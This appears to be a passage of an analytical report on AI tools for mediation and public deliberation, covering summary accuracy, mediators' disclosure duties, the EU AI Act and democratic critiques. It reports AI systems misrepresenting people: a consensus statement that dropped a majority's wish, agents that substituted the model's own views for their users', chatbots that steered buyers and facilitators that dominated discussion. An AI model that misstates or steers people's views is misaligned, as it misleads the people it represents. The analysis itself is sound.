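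Cunningham and colleagues also found that a common way of checking summaries can miss serious errors. They invented a debate in which one person wants to spend more on doughnuts, another calls this a waste of money, and a third would prefer pastries. They used BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, to compare four summaries with the whole debate, and then to compare each summary's account of each speaker with what that speaker had said.

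| Summary | Score for the whole debate | Score speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Supporter and opponent swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Third speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the usual measure, an accurate paraphrase scores worse than a summary that reverses two people's positions. When each speaker is checked separately, the paraphrase scores slightly better than both faulty summaries.

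Correctly identifying everyone's position is not enough either, because models that do this well can still describe people's reasons differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models distinguished support from opposition with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But when they labelled the main argument of each comment, one model produced an average of 137 themes and another 237, with little overlap between models. Some of these differences are only in wording, but officials who read different models' lists could still come away with different impressions of the public's reasons.

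A human reader who reviewed 40 of the comments after seeing the models' labels often came up with a description that no model had offered. Comparing the output of several models is a useful check, but they can all miss the same argument. The study did not test whether the missing arguments came mostly from minorities.

### When does a paraphrase misstate someone's view?

A mediator who carries messages between parties must avoid the "inappropriate gloss" that Opinion 518 warns about. Group statements nearly always smooth over differences. Bakker and colleagues published an example, chosen at random from statements on divisive questions, that shows how much a statement can smooth over.

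Three people answered the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The first thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because they would cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then called for stricter enforcement and for teaching people how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

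The statement omits that two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered. It includes the second person's reasons, but uses them to argue for education. A mediator who told the third person that this was what the other two thought would have clearly misstated their views. The statement came from a 2022 model, and nobody had yet had a chance to criticise the draft, so newer systems may well do better.

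The best defence of such a text is that it is a proposal, not a report. A mediator's proposal also differs from what either side asked for, and nobody calls it inaccurate. This defence holds as long as people know the text is only a suggestion and can see what the others want. But users of the Habermas Machine learn about each other's views only through its statements, so the same paragraph must be both proposal and report. The defence also fails if someone later publishes the text as what the group believes. Bakker and colleagues themselves warn that a consensus statement could be passed off as unanimous.

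A paraphrase breaches the duty to convey positions accurately when it changes what a person wants, why they want it, or what they would accept. Suppose Ewa writes that votes at 16 are a ridiculous idea because teenagers will vote as their parents tell them, and that no safeguard would change her mind. A statement could fairly report that "some of us oppose votes at 16 because parents would influence their children", which softens her tone but keeps her position and her reason. If it instead reported that "some of us would like safeguards against parental influence", it would turn her refusal into a condition. The others might then offer safeguards and believe they had met her objection.

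Developers could reduce the problem by separating the reporting of views from the drafting of a proposal. The tool would first report each position in a sentence or two, and the person who holds it would correct or approve the wording before anyone else saw it, much as a careful mediator repeats a message back to the speaker. The tool would then draft a proposal, label it as a proposal, and publish it with the objections of those who did not endorse it. In a consultation with thousands of comments, organisers could ask a random sample of contributors whether the summary reflects what they wrote, and include extra people with unusual views, since those views are most likely to be missing.

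## What must participants be told before they can consent?

People who receive an AI-written group statement need to know whether it reports their views or proposes something new. Mediators' codes require a longer list of disclosures, most of them before the mediation begins. These disclosures follow from the principle of self-determination, since a party who doesn't know who pays the mediator, or what the mediator will do with information shared in confidence, hasn't really agreed to those arrangements.

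### Conflicts that consent cannot cure

The Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution define a conflict of interest broadly. It can arise from the mediator's involvement with the subject of the dispute, or from any past or present relationship with a participant that reasonably raises a question about impartiality. The mediator must make a reasonable inquiry into possible conflicts and disclose what they find as soon as practicable. If all the parties then agree, the mediation can go ahead.

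Suppose the mediator in the roof dispute once paid the builder to mend a gutter. The mediator should tell the homeowner, who may well not mind. But a mediator who owns a quarter of the building firm must withdraw even if the homeowner wants to continue, because under Standard III.E the parties cannot consent to a conflict that "might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation". This is sensible, because the homeowner might agree only to be polite or to avoid waiting another month for a new mediator.

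AFCC's 2025 Family Standards are stricter in two ways. The parties' agreement must be a signed, informed waiver, and the mediator must look for "grounds of bias" as well as conflicts, and disclose them or withdraw. For example, a mediator's belief that young children belong with their mothers is a ground of bias even if the mediator has no connection with either parent. The bias requirement matters for software, which may have a bias that its developers know about even though it has no personal or professional ties to the participants.

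The family code is less clear about when a mediator with a conflict must withdraw even if the parties consent. It requires withdrawal if the conflict might undermine the integrity of the mediation, but a later paragraph only advises withdrawal ("should") if people might reasonably view the conflict that way. The most likely reading is that the mediator must withdraw if the threat to integrity is real and has a strong reason to withdraw if it is only apparent. The Model Standards require withdrawal in both cases.

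### Role, fees and private information

Under the Model Standards, mediators should have information available about their training, experience and approach, so a party may have to ask for it. The 2025 Family Standards require the mediator to give an overview of the process before the mediation begins, which should cover the mediator's style. A party who doesn't want the mediator to evaluate the case can then object before the mediator does so. The Civil Mediation Council's *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026), a British consultation draft, goes further by requiring mediators to ensure that participants *understand* the process, including that it is voluntary.

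A mediator who wants to take on a second role in the same dispute, such as arbitrator, must first explain what would change and get the parties' consent. An online marketplace could easily overlook this rule. If its AI mediator failed to settle the jersey dispute and the marketplace then decided the refund itself, using the chat as evidence, the seller would have bargained without knowing that the marketplace would use their messages this way.

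The Model Standards require mediators to give the parties true and complete information about fees, expenses and any other charges. A mediator may accept unequal payments from the parties, provided this does not affect the mediator's impartiality. With most AI tools, an organisation with its own interests would pay the whole bill, and nothing would be paid by the people who use a mediator on a shopping site or answer a council's consultation.

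The parties also need to know the limits of confidentiality before they reveal anything. The mediator should keep caucuses confidential and should not tell outsiders how the parties behaved, but can report whether they attended and whether they settled. Family mediators must explain the exceptions, such as a legal duty to report child maltreatment, and must discuss confidentiality again before any separate session. A builder who knows these limits can weigh the risk of admitting that the flashing was badly fitted.

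### Should mediators tell the parties about AI, or ask them?

Since mid-2025, professional bodies have begun to apply these duties to AI. The *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025), from the International Bar Association's mediation committee, cover uses and risks and include a sample statement for disclosing AI use. *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (Singapore Mediation Centre, Singapore Academy of Law and Microsoft, 2026) offers another. The Family Mediation Council's guidance for British family mediators is two pages of principles. The Civil Mediation Council's draft code has a rule on digital tools but does not mention AI by name, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Mediation Council Consults On Draft Code Of Professional Practice For Mediators* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed in April 2026.

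| Guidance | What the mediator does about AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| AFCC | Should get informed consent from all parties and explain benefits, challenges and alternatives | Before using any technology |
| IBA | Can use a sample statement to inform others | Before or after using AI |
| Family Mediation Council | Makes sure clients consent to the tool and to any storage of their data | Not specified |
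| *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* | Discloses use where law, rules or an agreement require it, and preferably where the position is unclear | Before or after using AI |
| Civil Mediation Council (draft) | Should ensure that participants have consented to digital tools | Not specified |

The main disagreement is over whether the mediator must ask the parties or only tell them. A mediator who has already used AI could use either sample statement. A party who learns afterwards that the mediator put their brief through a chatbot can complain but can no longer refuse. The Singapore statement also invites anyone with concerns to raise them, so silence counts as acceptance, and it names the tools only if someone asks. The IBA's statement is more specific. According to *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, it encourages people to identify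 their tools, refer to the terms of service, and confirm that they will not treat AI output as the final authority.

Other guidance is looser still. According to Chambers' *CAM-CCBC issues guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in arbitration*, a Brazilian dispute-resolution centre encourages participants to discuss whether disclosure is necessary. In Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, a mediator helping to draft separate Brazilian guidance compared the recent frameworks and found that they share principles such as human supervision and confidentiality, but that the form of disclosure remains contested.

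*Prompt Engineering for Mediators* is stricter about caucus information than its sample statement suggests. It advises mediators not to enter this information into any AI tool without both the party's consent and a clear, audited arrangement with the supplier. This fits the Model Standards, which forbid mediators from conveying such information to "any other person". The drafters in 2005 were not thinking of software companies' servers, but a company's staff may be able to read what a mediator uploads. For good privacy reasons, the guide recommends tools that organisations license over free public ones. Microsoft, one of the guide's publishers, sells such tools, and a mediator would have to disclose that kind of interest.

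A general notice can also leave out what a party would most want to know. The Singapore statement gives summarising and drafting as examples of how the mediator might use AI, but elsewhere the guide lists "profiling stakeholder interests and priorities" among the possible uses. A homeowner may be happy for software to summarise a contract but not to estimate how much they would pay.

The Slaw column takes a better approach by matching the safeguard to the use. It rates practising on invented disputes as low risk and live transcription as high risk, and it requires participants' informed agreement for the latter. The 2025 Family Standards, by contrast, define technology so broadly that the same paragraph on consent covers e-mail and large language models. The column is weaker on mediators' proposals. It advises mediators to use AI for these only in private preparation, and its sample clause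 for a mediation agreement refers to "professional support purposes". Few people would guess from that phrase that the mediator used AI to help choose the settlement figure they are considering. Disclosure should be most specific for the uses most likely to influence the result.

### Guidance for people, not for machines

All this guidance assumes that a human mediator is using a tool. *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* states that generative AI "cannot mediate" and cannot owe anyone a duty of neutrality or confidentiality. The Family Mediation Council calls human oversight critical. Under the 2025 Family Standards, technology should enhance the mediation process rather than define it. The Habermas Machine could not meet that standard, because there is no process without the software.

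The Civil Mediation Council's draft puts its rule on consent to digital tools in the part for individual mediators. The part for mediation organisations has a similar rule about clear purposes and safeguards but does not mention consent. An organisation that ran an AI mediator without a human one could therefore conclude from the draft that it did not need to ask participants for consent.

The IBA's definition of AI covers systems that generate content and excludes those that follow fixed rules. A disclosure limited to generative AI could therefore omit the fixed voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses to combine people's rankings, even though that rule determines how much influence a minority has.

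A presentation published by UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations body for international trade law, notes that existing duties on confidentiality, data protection and professional conduct apply to AI in mediation, but that their drafters did not have AI in mind.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law covers part of what the professional guidance leaves out. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider can omit it only if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant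 and careful person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in August, in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, that Article 50 of the Act is in effect but the EU has delayed penalties under the rules for high-risk systems. According to the UNCITRAL presentation, those rules might cover dispute resolution that produces legal effects.

The Commission also wrote guidelines on Article 50. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which would happen once every language version was ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Article 50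 duties applied from August, whether or not the guidelines had been adopted.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines list chatbots for e-commerce and complaints among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An AI mediator on a European shopping site would therefore have to do so, as would a live AI facilitator in a public meeting. A public version of the Habermas Machine probably would too, because a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction.

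In Europe, a chatbot that proposes a settlement must disclose that it is a machine. This duty does not apply when a person uses AI to help write messages, properly reviews them and sends them as the main contact, so a human mediator can send the same proposal, drafted by the same model, without mentioning AI. The law leaves disclosure to mediators' codes, which differ on whether it is required. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the Habermas Machine's drafts. Such editing would probably improve the statements, but under the same exception it might also end the legal duty to tell participants that AI drafted them.

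The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating or making purchases, to disclose the person they are acting for. This requirement would be awkward to apply if an AI mediator counted as an agent, because a mediator is supposed to act for neither side. An honest disclosure would name the marketplace or council that runs it.

Under a separate rule, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters such as politics or public services must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must check the substance, not just the spelling. If a council published a group statement on the voting age, the participants' critiques and votes would probably not exempt it from labelling, because participants are neither professionals nor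 responsible for the publication. But if a council officer reviewed the text and took responsibility for it, the council could publish it as the residents' view with no mention of AI. The software's provider must still put a machine-readable mark in the text, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. These marks are meant for detection software and would not alert an ordinary reader.

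Article 50 thus requires the most basic disclosure but little else that a mediator would have to tell the parties. A tool can comply without revealing who pays for it, what its developers trained it to do or how it counts votes.

### What participants in the experiments knew

People who used the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. That would satisfy the main requirement of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but a mediator's code would require more. If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, some participants trusted the result because they misunderstood how the system ranked statements. The researchers also could not have warned participants about convergence, because they ran the experiments partly to find out whether it happened.

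Other studies could work only if the researchers hid something from participants, such as the fact that the buyer in the jersey dispute was an AI or that some of the e-books were sponsored. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though ordinary research ethics still apply. The Commission's guidelines give the example of testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one.

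The exemption ends when someone uses the system or its output for another purpose. A university could test an AI facilitator on volunteers without telling them it is AI, but not in a pilot whose results would also guide a council's decision.

High satisfaction in these experiments is not evidence that participants would have accepted a possible slant, because they did not know about it. Researchers could give half the groups a full account of how the system works, then compare how many people in each half drop out, how they rate the system's statements and what they decide.

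### Does disclosure reduce influence?

Three experiments described earlier tested different kinds of disclosure and had different results. In Cheng and colleagues' study, knowing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

The warning and "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' study helped people see what was happening, roughly doubling the detection score. But even if the small drop in sponsored choices was not due to chance, the labels removed only about a seventh of the extra sales that the persuasive chatbot produced over the ordinary search page.

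DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked better, perhaps because it told people which way the model was biased. That would help them look for the bias, since knowing only that a machine wrote a text doesn't tell a reader which sentences to doubt. But the three studies also differed in subject, persuader and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the specific warning left almost three-quarters of the effect intact.

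None of these studies involved a group decision. The Habermas Machine experiments had no uninformed comparison group, so it is unclear how knowing that an algorithm wrote the statements affected endorsement. Some people might resist a machine's text and others defer to it. A warning could also do harm by leading people to dismiss an accurate summary of their neighbours' views.

A developer who discovers a slant should therefore correct it, and use a warning only for what they cannot correct. Similarly, mediators' codes require a mediator with a serious enough conflict of interest to withdraw, even if the parties agree to continue.

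### What an AI tool should disclose

The mediator's duties, adapted for software, yield seven disclosures.

1. That it is a machine. Participants should know which messages software writes and whether a person checks them. They should also know that the word "mediator" may not bring legal protection. The Model Standards forbid mediators to call another procedure mediation in order to gain the protection of mediation rules. A seller who confides in an "AI mediator" may wrongly assume that nobody could use the chat in court.

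2. Who built it, who runs it and who pays. Software cannot investigate its own conflicts, so its operator has to. Some conflicts will be too serious for disclosure to cure. If a marketplace refunds buyers from its own funds, it has a financial stake in every dispute its mediator handles. An AI company's statement writer would be a poor choice for a citizens' assembly on AI regulation. In both cases the equivalent of withdrawing is to use a tool from someone with no stake in the outcome.

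3. What its developers trained or instructed it to achieve. This is the equivalent of a mediator explaining their style. For the Habermas Machine, an accurate description would be that it writes and selects statements that it predicts the group will rank highly, and that it does not check facts. The operator should also disclose its own measure of success, particularly if that is a settlement rate.

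4. How it turns individual answers into a group result. In the voting-age example, three rules produced three different winners from the same ratings. Participants should know the rule before they vote, whether software chose the shortlist, and whether they can reject every option. Operators may object that people who know the rule will try to exploit it, for instance by exaggerating their ratings. That is a reason to choose a rule that is harder to exploit, since people cannot consent to a rule that the operator keeps secret.

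5. What happens to private input. A mediator keeps a caucus confidential, whereas a statement writer uses private opinions as raw material for a text that everyone reads. It can remove names, but in a group of five, a remark about raising a disabled child may identify its author. People should know this before they write, and know who else can read their words, how long the operator keeps them and whether a company will train models on them. Good answers are possible. The UNCITRAL presentation describes a tool called MAIA that runs on private servers, works only on documents the parties upload, and deletes data after five minutes of inactivity.

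6. How it is known to affect decisions. No code requires a human mediator to publish such figures, because hardly anyone has them. But under the 2025 Family Standards, a mediator must disclose known grounds of bias or withdraw, and a measured tendency to favour one side is a ground of bias. A duty limited to known effects would reward developers who never test for them. The reasonable inquiry that the Model Standards require into conflicts should therefore extend to testing.

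7. What the alternatives are. Participants should know that they can leave or reject a proposal, whether a human mediator or facilitator is available, and what happens if they decline.

A short notice could cover most of this. For a council consultation on the voting age, it might read:

> A computer program will write the statements you see. The council is paying for it. The developers trained it to write statements that groups like, and it does not check facts. It will use what you write, without your name, but others in a small group may recognise your story. You will rank the statements, and the group can reject them all. In past tests, people's views moved closer together, more often towards the side that began with more support. You can stop at any time or give your views to a member of staff instead.

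The notice should link to the details, including the exact voting rule and how long the council keeps the data. It would also need updating when the software changes. The Family Mediation Council advises mediators to check a tool again whenever its supplier updates it or changes its terms. Consent to a system with a known slant does not cover a new version that nobody has tested.

Many people will click past even a short notice. An organiser could check that participants "understand", in the Civil Mediation Council's word, by asking each of them two questions before starting, such as who is paying for the tool and whether the group can reject every statement. The organiser could then explain again to anyone who answers wrongly.

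## Do rules written for private disputes fit public deliberation?

Mediators' codes mostly concern how a mediator treats the people in the room. That makes sense when a builder and a homeowner are arguing over a roof, but public deliberation affects many people who take no part in it. Suppose a council consults 200 adults on the voting age, gives them an honest notice about the AI tool it is using, and gets consent from all of them. The 16-year-olds who might gain the vote were not invited, so they have not consented. This is only one reason to doubt that the same rules can govern public deliberation.

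### Refusing a deal and refusing a law

The right to walk away is a party's main protection in mediation, but it protects citizens much less in public deliberation. A builder who turns down a settlement isn't bound by its terms, but a citizen who rejects a group statement on the voting age may still have to live under a law based on it, as may millions of people who never saw the statement.

Giving every citizen a veto would not solve this, because one objector could block any change and whoever benefits from the existing law would win by default. Democracies instead bind people to laws they voted against, and justify this by equal votes, open argument and the chance to repeal the law later. Self-determination in the mediator's sense is therefore too demanding a test for public policy.

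The mediator's standard is still a reasonable test of whether people have agreed to a text that carries their name. Someone who loses an argument about the voting age has to obey the new law, but nobody should report that they supported it. A mediator's rules can therefore govern how a tool drafts and presents a group's statement, but they cannot determine whether a government may act on it.

Mediation and deliberation also differ in what counts as a good outcome. Parties come to mediation for a settlement, so most will be disappointed to leave without one. A deliberation can succeed by establishing exactly where people disagree. Residents might find that they agree about how mature teenagers are but not about how much parents would influence their votes, and a council could use that information. The codes allow for this because they protect people's right not to agree. The objection is stronger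 against tools and organisers that treat agreement as the goal.

### Does a mediator owe anything to people who are absent?

Mediators argued about absent parties long before they had AI tools. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Lawrence Susskind (1981) argued that mediators of environmental disputes should answer for the fairness of the result, including its effects on people who took no part. He was criticising a model borrowed from labour relations, in which a mediator has done well if the union and the employer are satisfied and the agreement holds. That model assumes that everyone who matters takes part in the negotiation and that the same two sides will meet again in a few years.

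In environmental disputes, it may be unclear who should take part, the damage may be permanent, and other people may treat the deal as a precedent. Susskind examined three mediated agreements. One arranged for a Massachusetts power station to switch from oil to coal. The parties did not seriously consider continuing to burn oil, and the public was not directly involved. Susskind expected the switch to worsen acid rain across the Northeast. Congressman Timothy Wirth mediated a dispute over Denver's water supply. Local environmental groups joined only after the main parties had agreed on the basic points, and the people who would use and pay for the water never chose anyone to represent them.

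Susskind concluded that a mediator should make sure somebody protects absent people's interests, and should probably withdraw if the parties are heading for a deal that would be unjust to outsiders. He proposed judging mediations by seven criteria adapted from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. These include familiar ones, such as low cost and the parties' willingness to comply, as well as wider concerns, such as whether the result seems fair to the community and sets a good precedent. He accepted that mediators who intervened this forcefully might lose the appearance of neutrality and the parties' trust.

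His evidence shows who was missing more clearly than it shows what happened to them. The acid rain and other side effects were predictions, and he could not tell from the records whether the mediators would have stopped an unjust deal.

In the same volume of the *Vermont Law Review*, Joseph Stulberg replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) that such a person would no longer be a mediator. People confide in a mediator because the mediator has no stake in the outcome. If they know that the mediator favours a result, they will hold things back and wonder whether the mediator has arranged the agenda, or even the meeting times, to get it. Wirth had publicly backed one side's position before stepping in, which a traditional mediator would treat as a reason to decline the job.

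Stulberg also doubted that a mediator could perform the duty. A mediator cannot speak for absent people because the mediator "does not know who they are, what they would have said" or what they care about most. To judge whether a deal was the best available for everybody, a mediator would have to study every technical alternative and forecast its effects on jobs, taxes and population. Nobody has authorised the mediator to block a deal that falls short. Stulberg thought the proposal amounted to inviting philosopher-kings into citizens' affairs, and that if mediation cannot protect the public interest, the remedy is a different procedure.

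The mediator can still question what the parties agree to. If an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, for example, Stulberg would have the mediator ask them whether it is lawful, whether they would accept its principle as a general rule, whether the authorities would overturn it, and whether it serves their own long-term interests. If they persist, the mediator can withdraw as a matter of personal conscience.

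Stulberg's account of the mediator's role is more convincing, but it doesn't protect future generations. The mediator presses the parties to think about outsiders who could block the deal, such as Denver's water customers, who might organise a protest. People who are not yet born have no such power, and choosing another procedure is no help once a government has settled on mediation. In a later essay for Boston Review, Susskind still listed as an open question whether fairness requires someone to act as a proxy for future generations.

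### A tool that drafts policy statements

Suppose an AI tool drafts a statement on the voting age from the opinions of the 200 adults. Developers who followed Susskind would have it consider the effects on teenagers, and perhaps decline to produce a statement that ignored them. A language model can easily write a paragraph on what 16-year-olds think, but this strengthens Stulberg's objection, because the paragraph would come from the model's training and instructions, and the adults might mistake it for evidence.

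A statement based only on the participants' opinions is not neutral towards outsiders either, because it will reflect whatever the participants want. Stulberg's questions suggest a compromise. Before the vote, the tool could ask whom each option would affect and whether anyone has consulted them. It would have to ask this about every option, including leaving the law alone, because asking about only one would be selective facilitation. People, not the model, should answer. The council could then invite some teenagers, or publish the statement with a note that none took part.

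On this approach, the duty to absent people falls mainly on whoever commissions the process, because they control the invitation list. Susskind also meant some of his practical proposals for governments to carry out, such as public funding for groups that cannot afford to take part.

Susskind also wanted at least some sessions open to the public and the press, which conflicts with the confidentiality mediators promise. Most public-sector mediators at the time preferred to avoid reporters until they had a settlement, but he reported that fully open negotiations over a development plan for Columbus had gone extremely well. An AI tool could protect both confidentiality and openness better than a meeting can, because the council could keep each person's opinion private while publishing the question, the tool's instructions, the voting rule, every draft and the totals.

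### What democratic theorists object to

Critics of the Habermas Machine question whether what it does is deliberation at all, whereas a mediator would ask whether it treated the participants properly.

Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed critique. The complaint that the procedure cannot end without an agreement is part of a larger argument that people in a democracy are supposed to form their preferences by defending them to others. Participants in the experiments only wrote and voted, always alone, so Palomo Hernández argues that any change of mind came from a text calculated to be acceptable, not from argument among equals. This goes a little too far, because participants could criticise the statements, which contained other people's reasons. But they could not answer a particular person or hear that person's reply.

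The critique also covers who set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that in democratic deliberation everything should be open to challenge, including the topic and the procedure. According to the article, however, generating questions is not strictly part of the system, so organisers could let participants choose their own. Mediators' codes support the criticism because they apply self-determination to the design of the process as well as its result.

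Other charges are weaker. Palomo Hernández calls the Habermas Machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. That description fits the 2022 forerunner, which averaged predicted ratings, better than the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings. Palomo Hernández also claims that the system treats its final statement as closed to further debate, but its developers call the statements proposals.

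A broader criticism is that the system connects individuals to software and leaves out the political parties, unions and movements through which citizens usually press their demands. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of these criticisms also apply to citizens' assemblies, and thinks that AI repeats or worsens the problem. A mediator's code doesn't address this problem, because it is written for disputes whose parties are already determined. Even if a tool followed the code fully with 200 residents, a council could use their statement to avoid dealing with a tenants' union.

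Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named their system the Habermas Machine because, in their words, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement, did not expect them to reach it, and in 2022 called consensus "unattainable". According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. This is embarrassing for the developers, but the system can still be useful despite its name.

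Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but doubts that it should generate consensus, citing concerns about the nature of the resulting agreement, its moral inclusivity, the idea of rationality implicit in it, and the implications for people's practical autonomy. The nature of the agreement matters because five people can approve the same sentence for five incompatible reasons, then disagree as soon as a council tries to apply it.

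In the essay for BLOG@CACM, Sætra adds that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other better. On this view, the system removes the friction through which people do much of the work of democracy.

### The developers' reply

Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer that every method of public decision-making gives something up. They rely on a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together:

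- political equality, in which everyone's voice counts the same
- participation by as many people as possible
- deliberation, in which people think the issues through

Elections offer equality and mass participation but little deliberation. Open online forums let many people argue, but organised or well-resourced groups can dominate them. Fishkin's deliberative polls combine equality with careful discussion but are hard to extend beyond a small sample.

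The developers illustrate the need for better tools with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and the public helped redesign it, and the new formula won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. A human mediator can combine five opinions but not a thousand, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues hope that AI could make this kind of consultation fast enough to be routine.

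They also answer the charge that the system forces agreement by saying that a statement setting out a disagreement counts as common ground too. To the criticism that people who never meet lack trust and empathy, they reply that nobody yet knows whether a good proposal, or its long-term acceptance, depends on trust and empathy. They see the system as only one stage of a longer process, so people could talk to each other before or after using it.

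They argue that any comparison between AI tools and face-to-face meetings should include the interests of people outside the room. A small assembly may build more trust among its members, but its recommendations can affect millions of people who took no part. A tool that could include everyone's views would narrow the gap between those who take part and those who are affected.

This is a good reply for adults with spare time, but it does not help future generations or the asylum seekers whose entry into the UK the virtual assembly discussed. The promise of scale is also untested, since the experiments used groups of no more than five. Within those groups, the system secured equality partly by giving up direct argument, which the critics say is missing. Both sides accept that the system leaves this out, but they disagree about how much it matters. An experiment could help by comparing groups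 that only use the system, groups that only talk, and groups that do both.

### Standards for facilitators and public authorities

Other professional standards come closer to fitting public deliberation. The International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004) is for people who guide group discussions of any kind. The OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* (2020) are for governments that commission citizens' assemblies and similar exercises. The OECD developed them with practitioners and academics and consulted the public before publishing them. The eleven principles are purpose, accountability, transparency, representativeness, inclusiveness, information, group deliberation, time, integrity, privacy and evaluation.

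| | Mediators' codes | Facilitators' code | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty-holder | Mediator | Facilitator | Public authority and organisers |
| Who takes part | The parties | All relevant stakeholders, where possible | A representative and inclusive group |
| Freedom to refuse | Each party can leave or reject any terms | The group agrees to the process and keeps its freedom of choice | No separate principle |
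| Influence on the result | No pressure, but proposals and opinions are allowed | Facilitator minimises influence | Question must be neutrally worded |
| False statements | Forbidden if knowing and material | No general rule | No separate principle |
| Use of the result | Up to the parties | Not covered | Authority commits publicly to respond or act |

The facilitators' code is stricter about steering than mediators' codes are. Members of the International Association of Facilitators promise to be "vigilant to minimize our influence on group outcomes", and to explain their change of role before offering knowledge that the group lacks. They also acknowledge that anything they do may affect the process. In the charity experiment, two AI facilitators wrote more than four-fifths of the words in their discussions, which would be hard to reconcile with the code.

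The facilitators' code is weaker on divided loyalties. A facilitator's clients include the group and whoever hired the facilitator on its behalf, and the facilitator is supposed to help the group produce "the desired outcomes". If a council hires a facilitator because it wants residents to support a bus lane, and the residents turn against the lane, the facilitator has to reconcile the original aim with the group's new direction. A mediator would have the simpler duty of letting the residents decide. The code also protects the group's freedom of choice more clearly than that of a member whom the others are pressing to agree.

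The OECD principles cover the duties of the public authority, which the other two standards mostly leave out. The authority has to link the exercise to a defined public problem and ask about it in neutral, plain language. It should also let the result influence public decisions and publicly commit to responding. Even with a tool that breaks none of a mediator's rules, a group could waste its time if the authority asks a loaded question or never reads the answer.

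However, none of the OECD's eleven principles specifically addresses whether the facilitator may press a reluctant participant, carry a misleading message or earn a bonus for consensus. Mediators have had to work out detailed answers because their parties can lose a house or a pension. It is therefore sensible to hold a tool to mediators' rules in its dealings with participants, and the public authority to the OECD's principles on whom it invites, what it asks and what it does with the answer. The exception is steering, where the facilitators' rule fits better than the mediators' because nobody has asked the tool for its opinion.

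### When AI agents deliberate for people

All of these standards assume that the people whose views count are taking part. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where this assumption doesn't hold because each user has an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. One of the website's designers, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine.

The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. The user chooses how often it looks for new discussions. It joins a discussion if its notes seem sufficient, and writes an opinion for the user. It then ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and can add its own if an important position is missing. The website uses the same method as the Habermas Machine to combine the rankings and choose a winner.

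The site has no rounds or fixed groups. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement stays there until the other agents adjust their rankings. Users can edit their notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them the recent action by their agent that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them. They can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it interviews them on that topic first.

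When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were suspiciously alike. Their average cosine similarity to others in the same discussion was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

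These results suggest that the underlying models were partly supplying their own views. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do an interview may already have had more unusual opinions. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since users might really agree. But it is hard to believe that 36 people independently chose the same opening words.

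Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using ten of the discussions. Two AI models judged whether each statement represented an agent's user better than a baseline a model had written in one step. The site's own method won 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of five for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

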